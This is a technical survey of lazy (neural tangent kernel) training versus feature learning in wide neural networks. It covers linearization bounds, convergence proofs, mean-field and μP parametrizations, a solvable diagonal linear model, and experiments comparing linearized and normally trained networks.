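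Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, point out that under the factor 1/√m, the total distance the weights move can't shrink to zero as the network widens, because they must move at least as far as the error divided by the steepest slope they meet on the way. The linearization works because the second derivative shrinks. Small changes to individual weights don't explain it, since the linearization's error depends on the total Euclidean distance. In a network like the one above but with a smooth nonlinearity, the size of the second derivative falls as 1/√m, so the network becomes nearly linear throughout a ball of any fixed radius around the initial weights.

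Liu and colleagues use this to argue that rescaling doesn't explain why wide networks are lazy. A large output scale is equivalent to a smaller target, since αf = y means f = y/α. This reduces the error factor in κ, whereas increasing the width leaves the error unchanged and reduces the curvature factor, ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖². They add that nobody shrinks the targets in practice, and that wide networks don't usually start with an output of zero.

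Their distinction is correct, but the two explanations are compatible, because whether you attribute the reduction in κ to width or to scale depends on which network you take as the starting point. A network with the factor 1/√m is the same as one with the factor 1/m and an output scale of √m. The curvature factor of the 1/m network doesn't depend on width, so relative to that network, the extra scale of √m accounts for the whole reduction in κ.

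Liu and colleagues also show that the kernel of some very wide networks changes even though each weight barely moves. This happens when the final output passes through a nonlinear function or when one of the layers is narrow. For example, the logistic function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and its slope is p(1 − p) at an output of p. If training raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9, the slope falls from 0.25 to 0.09. The kernel contains this slope squared, so it drops to 13% of its initial value, even if the kernel of the network underneath stays constant. Gradient descent can still train such networks successfully, as long as the changing kernel keeps correcting every pattern of errors.

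### One setting for all three routes

*The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) shows that these choices reduce to a single setting. The tutorial analyses a deep network of width n, and requires that the output change at a rate independent of width and that every layer contribute to the change. These requirements fix how the initial weights and layer factors depend on width, but leave one quantity free, the size ‖Δh‖ of the change in the hidden representation. It can range from order 1 to order √n, which is the order of the representation's norm.

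When a gradient step changes the representation by Δh, the linearization's error in the output change is of order ‖Δh‖²/n, where n is the width, while the linear part of the change is of order 1. At a width of 10,000, the error is about 0.0001 when ‖Δh‖ is 1 and about 0.01 when it is 10. The error becomes comparable to the linear part only when ‖Δh‖ reaches 100, as large as the representation itself.

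Dividing a lazy network's output by a number γ and multiplying the learning rate by γ² is exactly equivalent to changing the initial weights and multipliers of every layer. To keep training equally lazy as the network widens, γ has to grow with width in the right proportion. An experimenter who widens the network but keeps γ fixed unintentionally makes training lazier.

Researchers adjust this setting in experiments to control how lazy training is. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) varies a similar parameter between 1, for feature learning, and values near 0, for lazy training. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) uses a value of 0.00001 to approximate the lazy limit.

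Some parts of a network can also be lazy while others are not. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) defines laziness separately for each layer and for subsets of the weights that feed into it. It studies networks of increasing depth, whose scaling depends on depth through an exponent. Of the exponents from ½ to 1, only 1 keeps every layer from becoming lazy. In experiments with exponents of 0, ½ and 1, deeper networks consistently reached a lower loss only when the exponent was 1.

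### Why the proofs look circular

The estimate κ uses only the slopes and curvature at the start of training. Proving that training stays lazy to the end requires showing that the kernel stays close to its initial value, and Zhao points out that the obvious argument for this is circular. The kernel is stable if the weights stay near their starting point, and they stay near it if the error shrinks fast, because they stop moving once there is no error left to correct. But the error is guaranteed to shrink fast only if the kernel is stable.

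In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018), Du, Poczós and colleagues resolve the circularity for a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, an output scaled by 1/√m, and fixed output weights. They assume that no two of the N training inputs are parallel, which makes the smallest eigenvalue λ of the infinite-width kernel positive.

The first step is to show that small movement implies a stable kernel. The weights affect this network's kernel only by determining which neurons are active on which inputs. If no neuron's weights have moved farther than a distance R, a neuron can have switched on or off for an input of length 1 only if its initial weighted sum was within R of zero. The probability of that is at most about 0.8R. So if R is small enough, few neurons switch and the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above λ/2. The required R depends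 on λ and N but not on the width.

A stable kernel in turn implies small movement. While the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above λ/2, the error shrinks exponentially. Each neuron moves at a speed of at most order 1/√m times the error, so over all of training it travels at most a distance R′ of order 1/√m.

If the network is wide enough, R′ is smaller than R. Suppose some neuron eventually reached the radius R. Until the first time this happened, every neuron was within R, so the kernel was stable, and therefore no neuron could have moved farther than R′. This is a contradiction because R′ is smaller than R. So no neuron ever reaches R, and the kernel and the weights stay close to their initial values throughout training.

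This proof requires a width that grows as N⁶/λ⁴, and for 1,000 training examples N⁶ alone is 10¹⁸. Du and colleagues expected better techniques to reduce the required width. In their own experiments on 1,000 random points, fewer neurons switched in wider networks and the maximum movement was smaller, as the proof predicts.

A large output scale closes the circle in the same way. Zhao derives the bound

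‖θ(t) − θ₀‖ ≤ √σ_max · ‖initial error‖ / (α σ_min)

where σ_min and σ_max are limits on the eigenvalues of the kernel before multiplication by α². The radius within which the kernel is stable doesn't depend on α, so a large enough α keeps the weights inside it. In the two-weight example with α = 100, the kernel before multiplication runs from 2 to 2.02, and the bound is 0.0071, almost exactly the distance the weights moved.

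### Small steps are not enough

Lazy training requires a single linear approximation of the network, made at its initial weights, to stay accurate throughout training. This is a stronger condition than being nearly linear over each step of gradient descent, which is true of any smooth function if the steps are short enough.

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, make the difference explicit by linearizing a network afresh at every step. The final output is the initial output plus the changes from each of the T steps, and they approximate each change using the slopes just before it:

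f(x; θ_T) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σₜ ∇f(x; θₜ₋₁) · (θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

If all the slopes kept their initial values, the sum would reduce to the ordinary linearized network. Here, the slopes can change by any amount over the course of training, as long as they change little within each step.

The uncentred one-neuron network starts with an output of 1 and has to reach 2. At the final weights, a single linearization from the start gives 1.83, while linearizing again at each step gives 1.94 with the earlier learning rate of 0.1. Reducing the learning rate to 0.01 raises the step-by-step result to about 1.995 but leaves the single linearization at 1.83. The kernel doubles at both learning rates, so taking smaller steps does not make training lazy.

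Jeffares and colleagues compared the two approximations on a ReLU network of width 200, trained on 1,000 images to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. With small learning rates, the step-by-step approximation was almost indistinguishable from the network, and its error was orders of magnitude smaller than the single linearization's. Learning rates had to be smaller for it to be accurate with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient and so tends to take larger steps.

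The step-by-step approximation works for both lazy training and feature learning. We therefore can't tell which regime a run was in, or how far the network moved from its initial weights, just from knowing that the run was a long series of small corrections to one network.

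## What feature learning is and which settings allow it

Researchers usually describe feature learning as the opposite of lazy training, but they define it in three ways that don't always agree.

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) defines feature learning by how training changes the hidden activations, the numbers that neurons produce for a given input. A series of wider and wider networks learns features if training changes a typical activation in the last hidden layer by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero as width grows.

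*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2020) treats a change in the tangent kernel during training as the sign of feature learning, because a network whose kernel stays fixed is doing kernel regression.

Under a third definition, a network has learned features when its hidden layers carry structure that helps with the task, for example by grouping pictures of cats together. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) calls this the representation perspective and contrasts it with a dynamical perspective, which concerns only how training transforms the features.

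### Where the definitions disagree

In the earlier network with an output factor of 1/n and fixed output weights, every trainable weight had to move by about its own initial size, a relative distance of about 100%. If the neurons have no nonlinearity, each activation changes in the same proportion at any width, so the network learns features by the first definition. But its training is also perfectly lazy. The output is linear in the trainable weights, so the slopes and the tangent kernel stay constant and the network is identical to its linearization. Yang and Hu mention this kind of network as an exception to their main theorem.

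Conversely, the tangent kernel can change a lot while the hidden activations barely move. This happened in the earlier example of a wide network with a logistic output, where the kernel fell to 13% of its initial value.

Both kinds of change can occur without making the features more useful. Nam and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a negligible learning rate and strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. After 200 passes through the data, the similarity between the initial and final kernels of the last-layer features had dropped from 1 to 0.20, but accuracy was still about 10%, the same as guessing among ten digits.

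They therefore propose a different measure of how rich the dynamics are, which compares the last hidden layer with the output and ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 when the hidden layer has compressed its features to the minimum needed to express the learned function, about ten dimensions for ten classes. In the weight-decay run it rose from 0.59 to 1, correctly indicating that no feature learning had taken place.

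But rich dynamics by this measure don't guarantee a useful representation either. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.031 with the correct labels and 0.034 with completely shuffled ones. It fitted all the training labels both times, but with shuffled labels it reorganized its features around meaningless targets, and its test accuracy was 9.5% instead of 95.0%.

In another experiment, Nam and colleagues hid the correct answer in the first ten pixels of each training image and put random answers there in the test images. A fully trained network relied on those pixels and did badly on the test. A network that trained only its last layer used the whole image and did better. The fully trained network had learned the features that best fitted its training data, but those features did not predict the correct answers in the test images.

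### Several kinds of useful change

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, measure the task-relevant structure directly. They treat the last-layer representations of a class's inputs as a cloud of points, which they call a manifold. The clouds for different classes are tangled in a lazy network and become easier to separate as a network learns useful features.

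Their measure, manifold capacity, is roughly the number of classes divided by the number of dimensions needed to keep the clouds separable. To estimate it, researchers project the clouds onto random subspaces of fewer and fewer dimensions, randomly assign each class to one of two groups, and check whether a flat boundary can still separate the groups. For ten classes, the capacity is about 0.5 if they need 20 dimensions and about 1 if they need only ten.

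Chou and colleagues relate the capacity to the shape of the clouds by an approximate formula:

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

D is the effective number of directions in which a cloud extends, and R is the cloud's radius relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. With R = 1 and D = 4, the capacity is 0.5. A network could double the capacity by reducing D to 2 or R to 0.58. Both count as feature learning, but the first flattens each cloud, while the second shrinks its radius relative to its distance from the origin.

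When Chou and colleagues varied the output scale to make training more or less lazy, capacity grew more the richer the training was. The geometry of the clouds also changed in distinct stages during training, and it changed in different ways in networks with different degrees of richness. The paper treats these as subtypes that a division into lazy and rich training would miss.

### Neurons as a moving cloud

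The clearest mathematical picture of activations that keep changing at any width is the mean-field limit of a network with one hidden layer. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, write the output as an average over n neurons:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ σ(x; θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the list of neuron i's weights, and σ(x; θᵢ) is that neuron's contribution. The order of the neurons doesn't affect an average, so the function depends only on how many neurons there are at each value of θ. Mei and colleagues treat the neurons as gas particles, with θᵢ as the position of particle i. As n grows, the distribution of positions approaches a smooth density ρ(θ), which training changes.

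Each neuron follows the slope of a potential that depends on the current error:

Ψ(θ) = −E[(y − f(x)) σ(x; θ)]

E is the average over the data. The potential is low where a neuron's contribution would match the error that remains, so neurons move towards positions where they would help. As they arrive, the error changes and so does the potential. Apart from a factor for the learning rate, the density obeys

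∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇Ψ)

This equation keeps track of how many neurons flow into and out of each region.

A small example can be solved exactly. Each neuron multiplies the input by a weight w and then by a weight a, and the target is f(x) = 2x. The initial weights are drawn from normal distributions with variance 1, so the neurons form a round cloud in the plane of a and w. The function's slope is the average of aw, which starts at zero. While the slope is below 2, each neuron's a changes at a rate proportional to its w, and its w at a rate proportional to its a. The cloud therefore stretches along the line a = w and contracts across it. When training ends, the cloud is 2.06 times its initial size along the line and 0.49 times its initial size across it. The tangent kernel (after adjusting for the learning rate) has grown from 2 to 4.47, and the weights have moved a distance equal to 83% of their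 initial norm. These numbers don't depend on the network's width, provided it is large.

With an output factor of 1/√n, the average of aw has to reach only about 0.02 for 10,000 neurons, so the cloud stretches by 1%. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) covers both cases by multiplying the mean-field output by a scale α. Geiger and colleagues varied the output scale over 11 orders of magnitude and found that the boundary between the two regimes falls in proportion to 1/√n, the scale at which their networks match the mean-field ones.

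Mei and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent follows the density equation closely if there are many more neurons than weights per neuron, the steps are small, and training uses each example only once. In one test, a network of 800 neurons learned to distinguish two classes of 40-dimensional points with the same centre but different spreads. The distribution of the neurons' weights closely matched the equation's prediction throughout training.

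The squared loss is convex in the density, which means that the loss of a mixture of two densities is never above the same mixture of their losses. Training can still get stuck before it finds the best density, because neurons in a mean-field network move along continuous paths, even though they travel far. If the density consists of two separate clumps, for example, the share of neurons in each stays the same for as long as the clumps remain apart. Mei and colleagues prove a general convergence result for a version of training with added noise.

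### Why the usual parametrizations stop learning features

Yang and Hu extended this analysis to deep networks. They consider every rule in which the initial weights, the layer factors and the learning rate scale as powers of the width n. They discard unstable rules, under which activations or outputs grow without bound as n increases, and trivial ones, under which training does not change the function in the infinite-width limit. They prove that under every remaining rule, the network in this limit either learns features or trains by kernel gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both.

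The proof assumes a smooth nonlinearity and a number of training steps that doesn't grow with the width, and it applies only in the infinite-width limit. A network of finite width can lie anywhere between the extremes, as Karkada showed with a single setting for laziness.

The standard parametrization, the default in the software library PyTorch, gives the weights into each hidden neuron and the output an initial size of about 1/√n and uses one learning rate η for all layers. (The weights from the input to the first hidden layer are an exception, because the number of inputs is fixed.) Yang and Hu show that it can't learn features in the limit, and one step of training is enough to see why:

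- The gradient for each output weight is the activation it multiplies, which is of order 1. The step changes each of the n output weights by about η, in line with its activation, so the changes add up and the output changes by about nη. It stays bounded only if η is at most of order 1/n.
- The error signal reaches a neuron in the last hidden layer through its output weight, so it has size 1/√n. The step changes each of that neuron's n incoming weights by about η/√n. These changes also line up with the incoming activations, so the neuron's total input changes by about √n · η.

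With η = 1/n, the hidden activations therefore change by only 1/√n. At a width of 10,000, a learning rate of 0.0001 changes the output by about 1 and each activation by about 0.01. Raising the rate to 0.01 would change each activation by about 1 but the output by about 100.

The maximal update parametrization, or μP, removes this conflict by initializing the output weights at a smaller scale and giving each layer its own learning rate. The table shows how the three parametrizations depend on width under plain stochastic gradient descent, after absorbing any layer factors into the weights.

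| | Standard | NTK | μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial size of output weights | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Learning rate of the input layer | 1/n | 1 | n |
| Learning rate of the hidden layers | 1/n | 1/n | 1 |
| Learning rate of the output layer | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |
| Change in the last hidden activations | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1 |

Under μP, the error signal that reaches a hidden neuron has size 1/n, so each of its incoming weights changes by about 1/n. These n changes align with the inputs, so together they change the activation by an amount of order 1. The output also changes by an amount of order 1, because the output layer's learning rate is still 1/n. Every layer moves as much as it can without causing a blow-up, which is why μP is short for "maximal update parametrization". With one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to the mean-field limit.

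The smaller output weights also make the initial output vanish in the infinite-width limit. This output is a sum of n contributions with random signs and a size of 1/n each, so its size is about 1/√n. Yang and Hu prove that every stable parametrization that learns features starts from the zero function. The infinitely wide network then learns the same function from every random initialization, whereas the function learned by an infinitely wide lazy network still depends on its random initial function.

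Other ways of extending the mean-field limit to deep networks can prevent them from training. Yang and Hu point out that if the hidden weights are drawn at size 1/n, the function stays at its initial value. According to *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025), a later scheme called integrable parametrization still starts networks of more than four layers at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

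### Do features change in the lazy limit after all?

In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) dispute the claim that networks in the NTK limit learn no features. Each activation in a layer of width n changes by only about 1/√n, but the layer has n activations, so the whole vector of activations moves a distance of order 1 at any width. They confirm experimentally that this distance doesn't vanish, and prove that the correlation between the features of two data points changes during training. They suggest that the division into lazy training and feature learning may be too simple.

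This is right about the total change and agrees with Karkada's analysis, but the change still vanishes relative to the length of the activation vector, which grows like √n. Yang and Hu define the feature kernel as the inner product of two representations divided by n, and show that it doesn't change in the NTK limit.

Transfer learning is a reason to prefer the divided version. People often train a network on one task, then replace its output layer and train the new one on the same hidden features for another task. The result depends on the hidden features only through their kernel, so if the kernel is the same as before training, training on the first task has no effect on the result. Yang and Hu prove that in the NTK limit this remains true even if training on the second task updates the whole network. The small changes in the activations affect the original network's output because they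 align with its output weights, but a new output layer can't use them.

Yang and Hu illustrate this with Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. The vectors for American cities and states were essentially random in the NTK limit, but in the μP limit the cities and states formed separate groups.

### Why standard networks learn features anyway

Most practitioners still use the standard parametrization, and their networks do learn features. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests that these networks learn features because they have finite width and train with larger steps than the infinite-width analysis allows.

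Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, found that finite width isn't the main reason. The best learning rates in practice often fall like 1/√n, much more slowly than the 1/n the theory requires. At that rate, the calculation above predicts that hidden activations change by order 1 and outputs grow like √n. With squared loss, the error signal is the output minus the target, so it grows with the outputs and training becomes unstable. With cross-entropy, the error signal is the predicted probability minus the target, which is at most 1 in size, so the activations and gradients can remain stable even as the outputs diverge.

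Haas and colleagues prove that under cross-entropy, a standard network of width n with a learning rate of order 1/√n learns features in every hidden layer after the first, even at infinite width. The change in the first layer's activations still shrinks to zero. Under squared loss, the same rate makes training unstable, so Yang and Hu's conclusion still holds in that case. In experiments with networks up to 16,384 neurons wide, the largest stable learning rates closely matched these predictions. The powers of n differ for Adam, which rescales gradients as AdamW does, but language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters also trained stably at larger rates than the older theory predicts. Whether a wide network is lazy therefore depends on the loss function as well as the parametrization.

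### Extending the maximal update to depth and language models

In practice, μP is mainly used to reduce tuning. Since the size of each layer's changes doesn't depend on width, a learning rate that works well in a narrow network should also work well in a wide one. *Hyperparameter Transfer in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes how researchers extended this idea from width to depth, and then to settings for individual parts of a network, batch size and the length of training.

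Laziness is also a problem as networks get deeper. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to a running representation. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers a network of L such blocks that multiplies each correction by 1/L^p, where p is between ½ and 1. In its toy example, a block's correction is the product of two weights and the representation. For training to change the representation at a steady rate, each weight must change by about L^(p−1). The part of the block's effect that is linear in the weight changes is then of order 1/L, and the part that comes from the product of the two changes is of order L^(p−2).

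The ratio of the nonlinear part to the linear part is L^(p−1), where L is the number of blocks. With p = ½ and 100 blocks, the ratio is about a tenth, and it shrinks as the network gets deeper. Each block becomes lazy, even though the representation as a whole still changes. Only p = 1 keeps the ratio constant. Dey and colleagues call the resulting rule CompleteP because no layer is lazy with respect to any of the weights before it.

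Dey and colleagues tested it on transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with 2 to 128 layers. With p = 1, the best learning rate stayed nearly the same at every depth, which it didn't with p = ½ or with μP alone. Among models with 1.5 billion parameters (not counting word embeddings), CompleteP reached the same loss as μP with 11.8% less computation at the optimal ratio of width to depth, and with 34.4% less at 179 layers. They attribute the growing gap to μP's settings being tuned worse as depth increases, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of feature learning.

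*Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* extends the approach to optimizers that limit the spectral size of each update, which differs from its Euclidean length. It adds that a learning rate can transfer across depth even if some layers become lazy.

### A model that can be solved at every scale

Theorems about infinite limits leave open what happens in between. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, answer this for a linear predictor whose coefficients are differences of squares:

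f(x) = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ, where βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

The trainable weights are the u's and v's. They all start at the same value α, so every coefficient starts at zero. The model can represent exactly the same functions as ordinary linear regression, but gradient descent behaves differently because the slope of u² is 2u. This makes each weight change at a rate proportional to its size, so large weights grow faster than small ones.

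Suppose the only training example has input (2, 1) and desired output 5. Any coefficients with 2β₁ + β₂ = 5 fit it. The solution with the smallest Euclidean norm is (2, 1). The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (2.5, 0), which is sparse, meaning it has few nonzero coefficients.

Under gradient flow, the first coefficient's weights receive twice the push of the second's, because its input is twice as large. At the end of training, u₁ has become αe^ν and v₁ has become αe^(−ν), while u₂ and v₂ have become αe^(ν/2) and αe^(−ν/2). The number ν is whatever makes the output 5. Solving for it gives these results:

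| Initial weight α | β₁ | β₂ | Distance the weights move | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 2.038 | 0.925 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 2.422 | 0.155 | 1.49 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.492 | 0.016 | 1.57 | 79 |

Large initial weights lead to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, and small ones lead to a solution close to the sparse one. When α is 10, u₁ rises only to 10.05, so both coefficients grow at nearly constant rates, in a ratio of 2 to 1. When α is 0.1, u₁ has to grow about sixteenfold, and its growth compounds. It reaches 1.56, while u₂ reaches only 0.39.

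For any number of examples, Woodworth and colleagues prove that if gradient flow fits the data, it ends at the solution that minimizes

Q(β) = α² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4. If α is large, every βᵢ/α² is small, so minimizing Q amounts to minimizing the sum of squared coefficients. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log |z|. As α shrinks, the logarithm becomes nearly the same for every nonzero coefficient, and Q approaches a multiple of the sum of absolute values. No fixed kernel makes kernel regression minimize that sum, because kernel regression always minimizes a norm that comes from an inner product.

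The tangent kernel initially gives the two inputs equal weight. With α = 10 it barely changes, but with α = 0.1 it ends up giving the first input 15.5 times the weight of the second. The inputs are fixed, so all the feature learning in this model consists of reweighting them. Lavie and colleagues describe the same process in larger networks, where the kernel evolves towards the target function and can reduce the data needed if the initial kernel suits the task poorly.

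Woodworth and colleagues show that the sparse solution can generalize well from far fewer examples than the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. If only r of d inputs matter and the inputs are independent and normally distributed, the sparse solution needs on the order of r log d examples, whereas the smallest-norm solution needs on the order of d.

A moderately large α brings the model very close to the Euclidean solution, but in general α must be exponentially small to bring it close to the sparse one. In the example above, β₂ shrinks in proportion to α because the second input is half as large as the first. If the second input were nine-tenths as large, β₂ would shrink like α^0.2 for small α, and reducing β₂ tenfold would require making α 100,000 times smaller. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this is why the fully rich limit has been hard to demonstrate in experiments. A network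 can therefore be far from lazy without having reached the sparse solution that the theory predicts for vanishingly small initial weights.

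## Experiments comparing lazy training with feature learning

Multiplying a network's output by a large number makes its training lazy without changing the architecture or the data, so researchers can compare the two regimes in the same network. Chizat and colleagues did this with VGG-11, a standard image classifier with eleven layers of weights, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using output scales from 1 (normal training) to 10 million. Test accuracy fell substantially as the scale grew and then levelled off, as one would expect once the network behaves like its linearization.

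The experiments tested whether training was lazy by comparing which images activated each ReLU neuron before and after training. If almost every neuron is still active on the same images, the network has stayed close to its linearization.

### Linearized image classifiers

Linearization should harm wide networks less, so Chizat and colleagues also trained a VGG-11 with eight times as many channels per layer and a residual network, ResNet-18, with seven times as many. At an output scale of 10 million, on average 100% of the activations stayed the same. The table gives the accuracies on CIFAR-10 and published results for two methods that fit a linear model to fixed features.

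| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, normal training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, normal training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Fixed random features | not given | 84.2% |
| Fixed hand-designed features | not given | 82.3% |

Linearization lowered the VGG network's test accuracy by 28 percentage points and the ResNet's by 34. The linearized networks also did badly on their training images, even though they had more than enough weights to fit them all. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, which means that some eigenvalues of the tangent kernel are vastly larger than others. The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, so error patterns with small eigenvalues hardly shrink. The first VGG-11 experiment ran for about 27,000 steps. If each step completely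 removed the error pattern with the largest eigenvalue, a pattern with an eigenvalue a millionth as large would have shrunk by less than 3% over the whole run.

A fixed kernel can do better than this. Chizat and colleagues point out that *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* reported 77.4% accuracy without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), using a specially designed architecture that avoids the conditioning problem. The two fixed-feature methods in the table did even better, also without augmentation. Normal training beat the better of them by only 5.5 to 6.8 points. That gap is probably a better estimate of how much learned features help on this task than the 28 to 34 points lost by linearizing.

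Networks of ordinary width show a similar gap. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) compared two older image classifiers, LeNet and AlexNet, with their linearizations. The linearized LeNet was about 6 points worse on handwritten digits and about 20 points worse on CIFAR-10. On the digits, it did no better than logistic regression. The linearized AlexNet was about 19 points worse on a subset of the ImageNet photographs. Widening the networks reduced the gaps, but all except LeNet's gap on the digits remained large.

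Chizat and colleagues concluded that the wide networks that perform well in practice are far from the lazy limit. They left open whether some variation on standard architectures could make linearized networks competitive.

### When lazy training does better

Geiger and colleagues found that fully connected networks often perform better on real images with lazy training than with feature learning. They varied the output scale to move networks between the two regimes. At the boundary, the tangent kernel changes during training by about as much as its initial size.

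Each test used 10,000 training images, with the classes merged into two groups. Lazy training gave the lower test error in five of six setups with fully connected networks. The setups used handwritten digits, handwritten letters, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. The exception was a version of the digits reduced to the ten directions in which the images vary most, where feature learning was slightly better. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, did better with feature learning on CIFAR-10. On the clothing pictures, they did best in a narrow range of intermediate scales.

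Comparisons like these can be misleading if they ignore the randomness of the initial weights. In both regimes, the variance of a trained network's output across random starts falls in proportion to 1/width. Geiger and colleagues therefore trained up to 20 networks per setting and averaged their outputs. The test error of the average hardly depended on width, so wider networks had done better mainly because their outputs varied less across random starts. With averaging, lazy training still beat feature learning for fully connected networks on the clothing pictures.

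The result also helps explain an earlier observation that the error of such averages is lowest at some finite width. At a fixed output scale, widening the network eventually makes it lazy, which changes its performance.

Geiger and colleagues also mention a follow-up experiment in which they trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits with training sets of various sizes. Feature learning gave a lower error than lazy training at every size. With p training examples, the error fell like p^(−1/3) under lazy training and like p^(−1/2) under feature learning. A hundredfold increase in data would therefore reduce the error by a factor of 4.6 under lazy training and 10 under feature learning.

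Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, also found that networks in other realistic settings improved faster with more data than kernel regression with their initial tangent kernels. Kernel regression did better with the tangent kernel of a network already trained on a fixed number of examples, but it still improved more slowly with more data than the networks did. In these experiments, the kernel kept changing for most of the training run.

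Geiger and colleagues found that kernel regression with the network's kernel from the end of training had essentially the same test error as the network itself. So the final kernel captures the features the network has learned, but a kernel learned from a small dataset lacks the features the network would have learned from a larger one.

### A target that a fixed kernel learns slowly

For some targets, the advantage of feature learning is a theorem. Suppose the input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the target depends on only three of them:

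y = z_a + z_a z_b + z_a z_b z_c

The learner doesn't know which inputs are a, b and c. Researchers call this a staircase function, because each term adds one new input to those in the term before.

Kernel regression has trouble with the last term. With m training examples, its prediction is a weighted sum of the m functions K(x, x₁) to K(x, xₘ). The labels affect only the weights, so every possible prediction lies in an m-dimensional space that doesn't depend on the labels. There are d(d − 1)(d − 2)/6 products of three different inputs, and they are orthogonal as functions, so the fractions of them that an m-dimensional space can capture add up to at most m. If any triple could be the hidden one, the fraction of its product that the kernel can capture is on average at most m divided by the number of triples.

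| Number of inputs d | Possible triples | Most of the last term that 1,000 examples can capture, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4,060 | 25% |
| 100 | 161,700 | 0.6% |
| 300 | 4,455,100 | 0.02% |

This limit applies to every kernel chosen without knowing which inputs matter, including the tangent kernel of a randomly initialized network. A different architecture or a better-conditioned kernel has the same limit unless it was designed with that knowledge.

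A network that learns features can find the three inputs one at a time. Consider a hidden neuron with slope σ′(w·z), where w is its list of input weights. At the start of training, the network's output is about zero and the error is just y. The push on the neuron's weight for input i is then proportional to the average of y zᵢ σ′(w·z). The three hidden inputs receive different pushes:

- For input a, the term z_a in the target contributes the average slope, which is of order 1.
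- For input b, the term z_a z_b contributes the average of z_a σ′(w·z). This is roughly proportional to w_a, because the slope depends on z_a only through that weight.
- For input c, the last term contributes the average of z_a z_b σ′(w·z), which is roughly proportional to w_a w_b.

With 100 inputs, the initial weights have a size of about 0.1, so the pushes on a, b and c are roughly 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The average over m examples has a random error of about 1/√m, so it takes around 10,000 examples to detect a push of 0.01. With feature learning, the weight on a, w_a, grows first, and once it reaches about 1, the push on b is of order 1. Once w_b has grown too, the push on c is also of order 1. Under lazy training, w_a and w_b stay near 0.1, so the push on c never gets stronger.

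*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) lists many theorems that compare networks with kernels. In one, a network with a single hidden layer learns staircase functions from a number of examples proportional to d, the number of inputs. Going from 30 inputs to 300 multiplies that number by 10, while the number of triples of inputs rises more than a thousandfold. The constant of proportionality grows extremely fast with the size of the largest product, so the theorem shows how the sample size grows with d but doesn't give practical sample sizes.

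Another theorem in the list covers polynomials that depend on a few hidden directions in the input space, which needn't line up with individual input coordinates. The number of examples a network needs grows like d², whatever the polynomial's degree. Simon and colleagues describe the mechanism in these cases as the growth of first-layer weights within the relevant subspace. The three-neuron target that Chizat and colleagues used also depends on a few hidden directions. With 100 input dimensions, the test error of networks with an output factor of 1/√m rose as the number of neurons m increased and training became lazy. With the mean-field factor of 1/m, the error stayed relatively close to zero.

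Göring and colleagues ran the comparison on a harder staircase with 30 inputs and eight terms, the largest of which is a product of seven inputs. Beyond about 1,000 training examples, fully connected networks had test errors orders of magnitude below those of their tangent kernels. With 20,000 examples, one network reached a test loss of 0.0000002. There are about 2 million ways to choose seven inputs from 30, so by the counting argument above, any fixed kernel would on average capture less than 1% of the largest term from that many examples, leaving a loss of about 1 from that term alone.

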